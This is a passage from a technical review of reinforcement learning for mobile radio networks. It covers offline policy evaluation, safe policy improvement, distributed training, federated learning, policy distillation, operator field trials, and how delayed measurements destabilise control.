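Even with 50 useful records, the estimate can be poor. If the action gives 20 Mbit/s on average, with a standard deviation of 4, a plain average of 50 outcomes has a standard error of about 0.6 Mbit/s. The estimator has a standard error of about 2.8 Mbit/s, because its result also depends on how often the old policy happened to take the action. If there were 57 such records instead of 50, with the same average outcome, the estimate would be 57 × 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 22.8 Mbit/s. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N removes most of this error.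 Longer sequences are harder to evaluate because the weights multiply. Two such actions in a row would have a weight of 400 and occur in only two or three of the 1,000 records.

The estimator also needs the right value of λ. A fixed rule always takes the same action in the same conditions, so each action's probability λ is either 1 or 0. Vannella and colleagues estimated λ by logistic regression from one coverage indicator and one capacity indicator. The regression gives every action a probability above zero, including actions the rule would never take in those conditions, so the estimator produces a number even where no valid estimate exists.

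They trained one tilt policy with this estimator and another with the direct method, which trains a neural network to predict the outcome of each action. The direct method is less sensitive to random variation but can be wrong where there are few records. On records they had set aside, both policies scored better than the old rule, and the direct-method policy scored best. But the printed formula for the score divides by the number of matching records instead of the number of all records, which would turn the 20 Mbit/s in the example above into 400. The scores can therefore show that a policy improved on the rule, but not by how much. Nobody tested the policies on a live network.

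An operator could make future records more useful by occasionally choosing at random between settings its engineers already consider acceptable, and storing the probability of each choice.

### Keeping the old rule where records are scarce

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) lets the agent change only decisions for which it has enough records. Engineers set a minimum number of records. In each state, any action with fewer records keeps its probability from the baseline policy, and the remaining probability goes to the best of the other actions.

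In the illustrative table below, the agent has 1,000 records of similar conditions and estimates that tilting up is best.

| Action | Records | Baseline's probability | SPIBB, minimum 10 | SPIBB, minimum 50 | SPIBB, minimum 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 900 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Tilt up | 70 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Tilt down | 30 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With a minimum of 100 records, the new policy is the same as the baseline. With a minimum of 50, the agent tilts up 97% of the time based on 70 records, so the policy depends heavily on the choice of minimum.

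The same division limits the overestimation described earlier. The learning target becomes

r + γ [Σ_rare b(a′) Q(a′) + B max_common Q(a′)]

where b is the baseline's probability of an action in the next state and B is the total of those probabilities for the well-recorded actions. A rarely tried action with an inflated estimate therefore can't determine the maximum.

Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues applied SPIBB to a simulated network of 21 cells in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The method guarantees improvement over the baseline, but not good service. It assumes that the baseline is safe, that the agent knows the baseline's probabilities, that the minimum count is high enough, and that the baseline collected the records in the environment where the new policy will run. On a real network, a new building or a neighbouring cell with its own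 agent would change that environment.

The guarantee also applies less directly to their application. They describe each state by four continuous numbers, so exact states hardly ever recur and the program has to estimate counts from similar ones. Their printed formula sums the distances between states, which would give more weight to records from very different conditions. If their program used the formula as printed, its counts would not identify the well-tested actions.

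They tried SPIBB with two baselines, a rule taken from a real network and a half-trained DQN agent. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Average reward | Average of the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Half-trained DQN | −0.327 | −0.448 |
| SPIBB from its records | −0.278 | −0.399 |
| Operator's rule | −0.219 | −0.309 |
| SPIBB from the rule's records | −0.151 | −0.224 |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 |

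SPIBB closed 87% of the gap between the operator's rule and the best policy found. The minimum count for this test is 100 in the results table but 10 in the text. Ten is more plausible because the agent had only 100 records.

The choice of baseline affected how much the minimum mattered. SPIBB beat the baseline at every minimum tried when it learned from the DQN agent's records, but its performance was very unstable when it learned from the rule's records, especially in the worst cell. Vannella and colleagues suggest this is because the rule nearly always takes the same action in the same conditions. Most operators' records come from rules like this.

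### Offline methods for link adaptation

Peri, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning and Sequence Modeling for Downlink Link Adaptation*, compared three offline methods in Ericsson's simulator. BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) considers only actions that the old policy was reasonably likely to take. CQL (conservative Q-learning) allows all actions but penalizes high estimates for those missing from the records. A common form adds this term to the usual error:

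α [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, aᵢ)]

where aᵢ is the recorded action and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the recorded action has an estimate of 10 and an untried one has 28, the bracket is about 18. Training reduces it mainly by lowering the 28, since the usual error keeps the recorded action near its target.

A decision transformer is a neural network of the type used in language models. It learns to predict the next action from recent states, actions and rewards, plus the total reward that followed. Once it is trained, engineers give it the total reward they want, and it produces an action to match.

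Peri and colleagues first trained a DQN agent online in the simulator, then recorded about 400,000 of its transitions. They made a second set of records with an agent trained on half as much data. Operators don't have agents like these to collect data from. The table gives average throughput in Mbit/s over 50 random scenarios in the simulator.

| Method | Records from the fully trained agent | Records from the half-trained agent |
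|---|---|---|
| Agent that made the records | 16.02 | 15.89 |
| Plain imitation | 16.10 | 16.00 |
| BCQ | 16.11 | 16.00 |
| CQL | 16.10 | 16.05 |
| Decision transformer | 16.07 | 15.67 |

Peri and colleagues report that learned policies gained about 8.8% over the ordinary link-adaptation rule, which delivered 14.76 Mbit/s with its usual 10% failure target. With a 30% target, the rule delivered 15.51 Mbit/s, which reduces the gain to about 4%. The second comparison is fairer because the learned policies also failed in about 30% of transmissions.

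Plain imitation did as well as the offline methods, so most of the gain came from the online agent that made the records. The half-trained agent was less than 1% worse than the fully trained one, which left little room to show that offline learning can improve on a mediocre policy. The comparison shows that offline methods can preserve a good policy, but not that they can find one in records produced by the ordinary rule. Peri and colleagues say that collecting sufficiently varied data without harming a live network remains an open problem.

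When one version of the decision transformer was asked for a very high reward, it chose data rates so high that 83% of transmissions failed. Throughput fell to 13.94 Mbit/s, compared with 15.30 when the requested reward was low. High rewards in the records partly reflect good radio conditions, which the agent can't produce by choosing a higher rate. Basing the requested reward on the phone's latest channel report raised throughput to 15.73 Mbit/s.

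### CaRL: from records to a field trial

Sun, Jung and colleagues went further than these studies by also trying their system, CaRL (Cascade Reinforcement Learning), on a commercial network. CaRL spreads phones across cells that use different frequencies. The team developed it with records from a large US operator and describes it in *Cascade Reinforcement Learning with State Space Factorization for O-RAN-based Traffic Steering* (2023, revised 2024).

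The agent decides separately for each pair of a serving cell and a possible target cell. The eight parts of the state are the frequency, load and throughput of each cell, the time of day and the day of the week. The action sets six controls.

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Offloading permission | Allows or forbids moving phones from the serving cell to the target |
| Serving-cell limit | Starts offloading only when the serving cell's spare capacity is below this level |
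| Target-cell headroom | Accepts phones only when the target's spare capacity is above this level |
| Capacity difference | Sets the difference in spare capacity between the two cells |
| Signal filter | Rules out a target that the phone receives too weakly |
| Handover offset | Makes a handover to the target easier or harder |

The reward is downlink throughput, calculated as the volume of data divided by the time spent sending it. It includes no penalty for handovers or dropped connections.

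CaRL uses several small neural networks, or sub-policies, because one network would have to handle very different conditions. Another network, the factorizer, gives each sub-policy a weight according to the current state. If two sub-policies have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and propose offsets of 2 and 4 dB, CaRL sets the offset to 2.6 dB. For a new area, CaRL starts a new sub-policy from a weighted average of the old ones' parameters.

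The training records came from a conservative set of rules running on the real network. For example, if one cell was busier than another, the rules allowed offloading and raised the serving-cell limit by two percentage points. Sun and colleagues trained CaRL with a method called AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic), which imitates recorded actions but gives better ones more weight:

weight = exp(A / β)

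The advantage, A, is an estimate of how much better an action's result is than the policy's usual result, and β sets how selective the method is. With β = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 has a weight of 2.72 and one with an advantage of −1 has a weight of 0.37, so the policy imitates the better action about seven times as strongly. Because the policy learns by imitation, it stays close to settings that the rules had tried and is unlikely to discover very different ones.

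The researchers then tested CaRL in a digital twin built from the operator's cell locations, frequencies, antenna configurations and traffic. The twin covered two hours in areas of two US cities, one with 12 cells and 12,950 phones and the other with 18 cells and 16,194 phones. CaRL changed the settings every 15 minutes, so each test contained only about eight rounds of decisions. It achieved the highest throughput in both areas and caused the most handovers, though most phones had no more than five in the two hours.

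To validate the twin, Sun and colleagues show two indicators, data volume and the number of connected phones, for one cell over one hour. The twin followed both fairly closely. This supports the twin's model of ordinary traffic but not its predictions for changed settings.

### One week compared with another

The field trial took place in two areas of 12 cells each in the north-eastern United States, one near highways and the other residential. Sun and colleagues measured performance under the operator's settings from Tuesday to Saturday of one week and under CaRL on the same days of the other week. Average throughput was about 18.5% higher with CaRL, mainly between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m., and there were about 57% more handovers.

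They report a drop rate of around 0.02% and conclude that the extra handovers were acceptable, but they give no rate for the week without CaRL. If 0.02% of handovers failed in both weeks, 57% more handovers would mean 57% more failures, such as 31 failures in 157,000 handovers instead of 20 in 100,000. Even a successful handover can briefly interrupt a connection, and the reward did not penalize handovers.

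Sun and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the total traffic and its daily pattern were similar in both weeks. But the same volume of data could have come from phones close to the antennas in one week and far away in the other, which would change throughput. A repaired site nearby, a software update or different weather could also change it. Throughput improved on all five days, which rules out a single unusual day as the explanation but not a change that lasted all week.

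As in the Huawei and Samsung trials, similar cells with unchanged settings would have helped separate these causes. If such cells had gained 10% between the two weeks, CaRL's own effect would have been about 7.7%, since 1.185 / 1.10 = 1.077. The 10% is hypothetical because the paper mentions no comparison cells.

Sun and colleagues also combined offline training with online fine-tuning in the field trial, so it didn't test offline learning alone. They had left fine-tuning out of the tests in the twin to keep the two effects separate. The records may have provided a safe starting policy, and much of the improvement may have come from fine-tuning on the live network.

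### Results from 2025 and 2026

A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no results from a policy that learned offline and then controlled a live radio network, though operators and suppliers may have unpublished ones. Samsung's RAN Speed Optimizer comes closest, but it does not learn a policy from rewards. Outside the RAN, Microsoft tested a bandwidth estimator trained offline on more than 25 million Teams calls, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (2025).

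Kabeer, Nordin and Lau (2026), in *From Data to Deployment*, found a similar lack of live evidence for data-driven methods in general. They reviewed 72 journal studies published between 2022 and mid-2026. Of these, 45 only analysed data that had already been collected, four measured a network indicator after carrying out an action, and none reached sustained live control. The review excludes conference papers, so it could have missed some field trials.

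Recent studies report gains from offline learning in simulation. Alizadeh, Giovanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization*, used CQL and a decision transformer to set handover offsets between two cells, and improved on the usual rule by up to 7%. Eldeeb and Alves (2025), in *An Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Radio Resource Management*, trained several transmitters to choose which users to serve. They report a gain of over 15% in a score combining total throughput with the rate of the worst-served users.

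Bouton and colleagues came closer to a live network by replaying a week of real records. Their controller used the model's predictions to decide each hour which cells should sleep. In the replay, it proposed between 11.0 and 18.4 hours of sleep a day per controlled frequency band, compared with 4.5 under the existing rule. If all of a sleeping cell's load moved to one other cell in the sector, as they assumed, the share of measurements in which the receiving cell's load was at least 60% would rise from 0.4% to between 1.1% and 2.2%. The researchers couldn't estimate the effect on throughput, because the network never carried out the proposed actions. They conclude that the predictions and limits may need improvement before a field trial.

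Their simulation tests used much better training data, because the simulator had switched cells on and off at random in 100 different networks. *RAN-JEPA* (2026) describes a way to get some of this variety from real equipment. In the first two learning stages, its model learns how traffic develops from records without actions, including data from the operator CETIN. It then learns the effects of putting cells to sleep from a controlled testbed, where experiments can't disrupt customers. This makes good use of records that contain few changes, but putting cells to sleep may affect the operator's network differently from the testbed.

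## Dividing the learning between base stations and data centres

A live network generates far more experience than a simulator or a testbed, but it does so across thousands of base stations with little computing power to spare. The powerful processors used for training are usually in data centres. An operator that wants to learn from live experience therefore has to decide what each site computes and what the sites send to one another.

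### What can run where

Base stations have to make the fastest decisions themselves. Soldati, Tatino and colleagues (2026), in *When AI has no time to think*, put the time available for link adaptation at 10–30 microseconds on mid-band 5G frequencies and about 5 microseconds on high-band ones. In that time, the software must fetch its inputs and choose a data rate for every scheduled phone in every cell that the processing unit serves. If there are 12 phones, 30 microseconds leaves 2.5 microseconds for each.

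Soldati and colleagues timed neural networks on a server processor and a graphics processor. Networks with 0.5–1 million parameters were too slow for link adaptation on either. The graphics processor calculates faster, but it takes so long to start each calculation that the server processor often ran small networks faster. Handling many requests together would spread the startup time across them, but in link adaptation one decision can change the inputs to the next.

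An operator could divide the work as follows.

| Site | Work | Time available | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base station | Chooses actions with a small policy and records the results | Microseconds for link adaptation | Selected records |
| Regional site | Collects, filters and stores records, and may run slower policies | Seconds to minutes | Batches for training |
| Data centre | Trains and tests new policies | Hours to days | New policies |

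Demirel and colleagues describe two ways to connect base stations and data centres. In the first, base stations convert their measurements into states, actions and rewards before sending them, which may require the supplier's own interfaces. In the second, base stations send raw measurements over standard interfaces and the management system converts them. The second makes it easier to combine equipment from different suppliers, but the standard formats may not suit the learning method.

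### Actors, a learner and the memory between them

Actors apply the policy and collect experience, which a replay memory stores as transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A learner draws batches of transitions from the memory, uses them to update the policy's neural network, and periodically sends the new version to the actors.

Demirel and colleagues used 40 actors, each connected to 14 simulations. Together the actors produced about 5,300 transitions a second, while the learner processed about 51,200, so it used each transition roughly ten times.

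In prioritised replay, the learner draws some transitions more often than others. The priority p is usually the size of the error in the agent's estimate:

p = |r + γ max Q′ − Q|

In the earlier Q-learning example, the estimate was 100 and the target 107, so the priority would be 7. The probability of drawing transition i is

Pᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α

where α sets how much priorities matter. With Demirel and colleagues' value of 0.6, the learner draws a transition with a priority of 8 about 3.5 times as often as one with a priority of 1. Furukawa and Matsutani (2023), in *Accelerating Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning by In-Network Experience Sampling*, explain why the learner doesn't simply take the highest priorities. It would leave other transitions unused for a long time and could fit the network too closely to a narrow set of events.

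The memory can be spread over several machines. Demirel and colleagues divided theirs into four parts, and the learner drew from each in proportion to that part's total priority, so each transition was as likely to be drawn as it would be from a single memory. If two regional sites had total priorities of 300 and 100, a batch of 512 would contain about 384 transitions from the first and 128 from the second.

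### When actors use an outdated policy

Demirel and colleagues' learner sent out a new version of the policy about every five seconds. Its memory could hold 16 million transitions, or about 50 minutes of experience, so it mixed experience from about 600 versions.

Q-learning works fairly well with data collected by an old policy. Its target uses the reward for the recorded action and the highest estimated value in the next state, so it doesn't matter why the old policy chose that action. Targets that add up the rewards of several steps are less suited to this data, because the later rewards also depend on the old policy's later choices. Demirel and colleagues used one-step targets, which avoid this problem.

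Methods that adjust the policy directly, such as PPO, need the same kind of weights as the inverse-propensity estimator. If the current policy is ten times as likely as the old one to choose an action, the transition gets a weight of 10, and a few such transitions could dominate an update. Engineers often cap these weights, which steadies training but leaves some bias.

As with operators' records, the weights can't correct for actions that the old policy never took. Phones served by an outdated actor also don't benefit from any improvements in the new version. Engineers can track the problem by storing the policy version and the probability of the chosen action with every transition.

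Frequent updates use a lot of transport capacity. The neural network that Demirel and colleagues recommend has about 340,000 parameters, or 10.9 Mbit at 32 bits each. Sending a copy to each of 10,000 cells every five seconds would take about 22 Gbit/s, compared with 30 Mbit/s for hourly updates. A live network would therefore probably use much older policies than the simulation did.

### How much experience to send

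Suppose a record of one decision takes 200 bytes, enough for 50 numbers of 32 bits. With one decision per millisecond in each of 10,000 cells, the network produces

200 bytes × 8 bits × 1,000 per second × 10,000 cells = 16 Gbit/s

or about 173 terabytes a day. Keeping 1% of the records reduces this to 160 Mbit/s, or 1.7 terabytes a day. These figures are illustrative, and a busy cell can make several decisions per millisecond.

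The result depends heavily on the size of each transition. Furukawa and Matsutani trained an agent on the Atari game Breakout, where the state is a set of screen images and each transition takes about 210 kilobytes. At that size, the same network would produce about 17 Tbit/s.

Furukawa and Matsutani also tested moving the memory to a server between the actors and the learner, so that only the sampled batches went on to the learner. This cut the communication time for sampling by 22–29%. In a mobile network, a regional site could hold the memory.

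The arrangement reduces traffic to the learner only if the actors produce more experience than the learner uses. In Demirel and colleagues' simulations, the learner read each transition about ten times, so storing the transitions away from the learner would have increased traffic tenfold unless it kept copies. The ratio is reversed in the 10,000-cell example, where the cells produce 10 million transitions a second and even 1% of them is about twice what Demirel and colleagues' learner could process. Sending more would not help without a faster learner, so it matters more which records are sent than how many.

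### How selection biases learning

Failures are informative, so an engineer might keep all of them and only 1% of the successes. Suppose a data rate carries 5 bits per symbol and succeeds 90% of the time, so it delivers 4.5 bits on average. Out of 100,000 transmissions, the base station would keep 10,000 failures and 900 successes. A learner that treated these records as a representative sample would estimate an average of 0.41 bits and abandon a good data rate.

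The remedy is to weight each record by one over its probability of being kept, as in the inverse-propensity estimator. Each kept success then counts 100 times, and the average returns to 4.5. The base station must store that probability with the record and keep at least a few records of every kind.

Selecting records by conditions known before the action is safer. For example, a base station could keep every transmission to fast-moving phones and 1% of the rest. The records would still show correctly how well each data rate works for fast phones. However, the policy's inputs must then include the phone's speed, or the learner would mix the two groups and give the fast phones too much weight.

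Prioritised replay also selects partly by outcome, since an unexpected failure produces a large error. The usual correction multiplies each transition's effect on the update by

wᵢ = (1 / (N Pᵢ))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the memory. With β = 1 the correction is complete. Demirel and colleagues list a β of 0.4, so the transition with a priority of 8 still has about 2.1 times the influence of the one with a priority of 1. Random failures can also keep high priorities however well the agent has learned, because no policy can predict them.

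Filtering can also break up sequences. Demirel and colleagues treat the up to five attempts to deliver a packet as a single episode. If the base station discards the second attempt, the first no longer has a next state. It is better to keep or discard all of a packet's attempts together, and to store a small random sample as a check on everything else.

### Training without pooling the records

Lu and colleagues note that training data may be spread across operators and suppliers, which limits central training. In federated learning, each site trains its own copy of the model and sends only the updated parameters to a server. Federated averaging combines them according to the number of samples at each site:

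w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the model from site k, nₖ is its number of samples and n is the total. If one site has 1,000 samples and a parameter of 0.2, and another has 3,000 samples and a parameter of 0.6, the shared value is 0.5. The server sends the shared model back and the sites train again. Busy cells have the most influence, but if sites filter their records differently, nₖ no longer reflects how much traffic they carried.

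The method works less well when cells differ. Suppose the model has a single parameter, the number of decibels to subtract from phones' channel reports. A rural cell does best with 1 dB and a city cell with 6 dB, and errors cost four times as much in the city:

rural loss = (w − 1)², city loss = 4(w − 6)²

If each site has the same number of samples, training on the pooled records would give w = 5 and a total loss of 20. If each site first trains to its own best value, federated averaging gives w = 3.5 and a total loss of 31.25. Averaging does not account for how much each site's loss increases as w moves away from that site's best value.

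Sites can reduce this drift by averaging after every small training step, which gives a value of 5 in this example but requires much more communication. They can also penalize large departures from the shared model or average only among similar cells. Even a value of 5 suits neither cell perfectly. A model whose inputs identify the type of cell can subtract 1 dB in one and 6 dB in the other. Demirel and colleagues use such inputs for their centrally trained policy.

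Federated learning also moves the training to sites that may lack the computing power for it. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the processing units in base stations commonly run at full capacity already. Training at a regional site for a group of cells is more practical.

Sharing updates keeps the raw records at each site, but the updates can still reveal what the records contain. For example, a model might predict wx + b from a phone's signal strength x. For one record, the gradient is δx for w and δ for b, where δ depends on the prediction error. Dividing the first by the second gives x, so gradients of −220 and 2 reveal a signal strength of −110 dBm. Averaging over many records makes this much harder but doesn't guarantee privacy.

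Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a simple version, one site adds a random number to its update and another subtracts the same number, so only the sum is meaningful. Adding noise that doesn't cancel gives stronger protection but makes the model less accurate. Neither method stops a site from sending a poisoned update, and hiding individual updates makes poisoned ones harder to spot.

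3GPP's specification TS 23.288 has included federated learning for the core network since Release 18. One analytics function acts as the server, and others train on their own data. These functions produce statistics and forecasts, such as expected load, that other parts of the core network can use to make decisions. The specification doesn't cover training a policy for the radio network, and it is unclear whether any operator uses federated learning for control.

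### Ericsson's link-adaptation study

Demirel and colleagues centrally trained one link-adaptation policy for many kinds of cell. They used up to 240,000 simulated scenarios, which varied in conditions such as cell size, traffic and users' speed and supplied about 3 billion transitions. They then compared the policy with the ordinary rule in five simulated test scenarios. The table gives the throughput gains in four of these for the network size they recommend, and splits the fully loaded scenario by antenna type.

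| Simulated conditions | Throughput gain |
|---|---|
| Constant downloads, ordinary antennas | 8.5% |
| Constant downloads, large antenna panels | 13.0% |
| Phones travelling at 100–200 km/h | 19.3% |
| Bursty traffic | 8.4% |
| Mixed traffic in nine cells | 6.4% |

They summarize these results as gains of about 10% under constant load and 20% at high speed. The high-speed result is encouraging because training included speeds only up to about 108 km/h. In the abstract, they also report "up to 4x and 2x throughput gains" for bursty and mixed traffic. These multiples seem to compare the policy's gain with that of a policy trained only for constant downloads, since the gains over the ordinary rule were only about 8% and 6%.

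The ordinary rule used a fixed target of 10% failures. In Peri and colleagues' simulations, a higher target halved the learned policies' advantage, so changing the target might also achieve some of this gain.

The researchers also tested graph networks. For each phone, the model treats the serving cell and the strongest neighbouring cells as connected points and combines their features, such as antenna type, power and load. A graph attention network learns how much weight to give each neighbour. In a nine-cell simulation, it delivered about 30% more throughput than the plain neural network, but the two performed similarly in smaller layouts. Nine cells are too few to show how the method would perform across a city.

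To extend the design to real networks, Demirel and colleagues propose training in simulation first and then continuing with experience from base stations. This would reduce the simulation gap, but exploration would again be a problem. In their simulations, each actor chose a fixed share of its actions at random, from 40% for the first actor to about 0.02% for the last. A base station using the highest setting would pick 40% of its users' data rates at random. A live system would need to explore much less, so it would learn more slowly about rates it seldom tried.

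The policy is also too large to run in time. Soldati and colleagues say that a network of about 115,000 parameters already takes longer than link adaptation allows, and the recommended one has three times as many.

### Shrinking the policy to fit a base station

Policy distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Khosravi and colleagues set the limits for existing base-station hardware at under 1 Mb and 100 microseconds. If Mb means megabits, their 105,000-parameter teacher is too large, since it takes 3.4 Mbit at 32 bits per parameter. The three students take 0.11 to 0.48 Mbit.

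The student learns from the teacher's estimates for all the data rates in a given state, which tell it more than the chosen action alone. A formula first turns these estimates into probabilities:

tₐ = exp(qₐ / τ) / Σ exp(q_b / τ)

Here qₐ is the teacher's estimate for action a. The temperature τ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. With estimates of 4.0, 3.8 and 2.0, a τ of 1 gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07, while a τ of 0.1 gives 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero. Training then minimizes the difference between these and the student's own probabilities sₐ:

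Σ tₐ ln(tₐ / sₐ)

Khosravi and colleagues trained students in two ways. In one, a student imitated one broadly trained teacher, using about 20 million examples from 1,000 varied simulations. In the other, it imitated three teachers, each trained for one kind of environment. The table gives each student's largest loss relative to its teacher in three simulated tests.

| Student's parameters | Throughput, one teacher | Reward, one teacher | Throughput, three teachers | Reward, three teachers |
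|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.21% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | No loss | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 3,500 | 0.54% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 3.7% |

The paper's text gives the largest reward loss with one teacher as 1.7%, but its results table shows 2.2%. Either figure is small for a network one-thirtieth the size of its teacher.

A 3,500-parameter network trained directly by reinforcement learning did much worse. It delivered 10–25% less throughput than the teacher, which beat the ordinary rule by 12% on average, so the small network roughly matched the rule at best. This suggests that a small network can represent a good policy but has trouble learning one by trial and error.

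The tests all used constant downloads, so they don't show whether students also imitate the teacher well when traffic comes in bursts. Khosravi and colleagues didn't report running times, and their limit of 100 microseconds is looser than the 10–30 microseconds that Soldati and colleagues later gave. However, Soldati and colleagues' timings suggest that students of this size can meet the tighter limit on a server processor.

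If the agent learns on a live network, the policy that chooses actions during training must also be fast enough, so distilling only after training isn't sufficient. Soldati and colleagues propose keeping a large teacher in the data centre and regularly distilling it into small students, which act in the base stations. The teacher then learns from the students' experience. They report that the students matched the teacher closely, again in simulation. On a live network, the students would lag behind the teacher between updates, so the teacher would need a learning method that can use another policy's actions.

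### What operators have tested on live networks

Ericsson sells a link-adaptation program that runs in the base station, and several operators have tried it. Ericsson (2025) announced that a field test with Bell Canada raised downlink throughput by up to 20% and spectral efficiency, the amount of data delivered per unit of radio spectrum, by up to 10%. The announcement doesn't give the number of sites, the length of the test or the method of comparison.

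The trials with T-Mobile US were larger. Ericsson (2026) reported gains of up to 15% in downlink throughput and close to 10% in spectral efficiency over rule-based methods. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson* adds that the trials began in early spring 2025 and spread to markets including Los Angeles, New York and Salt Lake City, with a commercial launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. Ericsson said the results at scale matched earlier tests in limited areas. That would be good evidence that the software works in varied conditions, but the company hasn't published results for individual markets.

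BT has gone beyond trials and deployed the software across its EE network in London, according to Voice&Data's *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network*. BT claims that average download throughput rose by 26% and spectral efficiency by more than 13%. It installed the software remotely on existing equipment.

Throughput can rise by more than spectral efficiency because faster transmissions leave more capacity free. In a simple model where phones share a cell equally, the average download speed is the cell's capacity minus the traffic it carries. If a cell is half full and its capacity rises by 13%, the speed rises from 0.5 to 0.63 of the original capacity, a gain of 26%. In a cell that is three-quarters full, the same improvement would raise the speed by 52%. BT's two figures are therefore consistent, but a throughput gain in one network doesn't predict the gain in another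 with a different load.

Other operators have tested the same kind of software. Ericsson (2026) announced a trial with Optus in areas of weak coverage in Australia, and SoftBank (2026) tested the software on its commercial 5G network in Japan. Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial* reports a test in Madrid in July 2026. Tomás (2026) reports in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* that Ericsson had about 15 customers with live deployments or trials of AI in the RAN by September. This makes link adaptation one of the most widely tested uses of a neural network to control live radio transmissions.

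The Bell and T-Mobile announcements don't say whether Ericsson trained the software by reinforcement learning. Ericsson describes the T-Mobile version as a neural network that predicts radio conditions, a description that could equally apply to a predictor trained on past examples. The gains resemble those in Demirel and colleagues' simulations, but the similarity isn't evidence that the product uses their method.

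The announcements also don't say whether the software keeps learning in service. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AT&T and Ericsson boost Cloud RAN performance with AI-native software* calls it "a learning algorithm that continuously assesses" the channel, but a fixed neural network can also assess the channel continuously. If the neural network is fixed, BT's base stations only have to run it. If it learns from live traffic, BT would also need to know what data leaves its base stations, where the training takes place and who approves each new version.

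## Acting on late, missing or false measurements

An agent can act only on the measurements that reach it, wherever the operator trained it. On a live network, some measurements arrive late, some never arrive and a few may be false.

### One measurement on its way to an action

Suppose a bus turns a corner and the signal reaching a passenger's phone drops from −90 to −110 dBm. Phones smooth their readings before reporting them, commonly by averaging each new reading with the previous result. The phone would report −100 dBm, followed by −105 and −107.5, so it needs several readings to get close to the true value.

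The base station combines such reports into indicators for the whole cell, and an xApp subscribes to these indicators. *xDevSM* (2026) describes how the xApp checks which measurements the base station offers, selects some and sets the conditions for sending them. An xApp can't get a measurement that the base station doesn't support.

Several xApps may need the same indicator at different intervals. *Power-Efficient RAN Intelligent Controllers Through Optimized KPI Monitoring* (2025) proposes collecting it for all of them at the shortest interval, if the slower xApps can tolerate slightly outdated values. If one xApp needs data every 10 ms and another every 25 ms, the second would sometimes get a value that is 5 ms old.

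An rApp usually waits much longer. When the management system collects 15-minute averages, the reading from 18:01 goes into the average for 18:00 to 18:15. If the file arrives at 18:20 and the rApp changes a setting at 18:30, the reading is 29 minutes old by then and the bus is in another district.

Some reports never arrive, and the missing ones are often the most important, because phones that lose coverage stop reporting. Filling the gaps with zeros makes the problem worse, because a load of 0% looks like an empty cell and a signal strength of 0 dBm is 100 million times as strong as −80 dBm.

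Measurements can also be mislabelled. In *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, a survey of Open RAN data, Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that suppliers use different names, reporting intervals and interpretations for similar measurements. For example, if one supplier's timestamps mark the start of a 15-minute interval and another's mark the end, two readings for the same interval will appear to be 15 minutes apart.

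Delays also occur after the agent acts. *SoK* (2026) distinguishes the acknowledgement of a command from a later change in the performance indicators, and concludes that someone has to check the outcome. If a log pairs each action with the next indicator to arrive, results from before the action took effect may be wrongly attributed to it.

### Inputs of different ages

Demirel and colleagues note that an agent's inputs often have different ages. Old data on a neighbouring cell's antenna type is usually harmless because the type rarely changes, but the cell's load can change within minutes and the radio channel within milliseconds.

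Suppose cell A is at 80% load and cell B, with the same capacity, is at 40%. The agent moves enough phones to bring both to 60%. At its next decision it has A's new figure but B's old one, so it reads 60% and 40% and moves more phones. This leaves A at 50% and B at 70%.

The cells never had loads of 60% and 40% at the same time. An agent trained in a simulator that supplies both loads at once can't learn there that such a pair may be false. Engineers can add the age of each input to the policy's inputs and train the policy with delays and gaps copied from the live network's logs. Without such training, the policy won't learn how to use the ages.

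### How a delay makes a good correction harmful

Old measurements can cause trouble even if they all have the same age. Let x be the difference in load between two cells, in percentage points. At each step, the agent moves enough phones to correct a fraction k of the difference measured d steps ago:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Without a delay, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − k, so the difference shrinks toward zero if k is between 0 and 2 and disappears in one step if k = 1.

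With a delay of one step, the equation has solutions proportional to zᵗ, where z² − z + k = 0. If k is above 1/4, both values of z are complex numbers of size √k. The difference then swings above and below zero, and the swings grow or shrink by a factor of √k per step on average. They die out only if k is below 1. For a delay of d steps, the limit on k is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is about 0.618 for two steps and 0.445 for three.

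The table traces the difference for a few steps. It was 10 points when the agent started and one step earlier.

| Step | k = 1.2, no delay | k = 1.2, one-step delay | k = 0.5, one-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −14 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −11.6 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 5.2 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 19.1 | −1.25 |

In the middle column, the agent's first correction overshoots slightly. The agent then receives the original difference of 10 a second time and corrects for it again, which takes the difference to −14. By step 5 the imbalance is almost twice what it was at the start.

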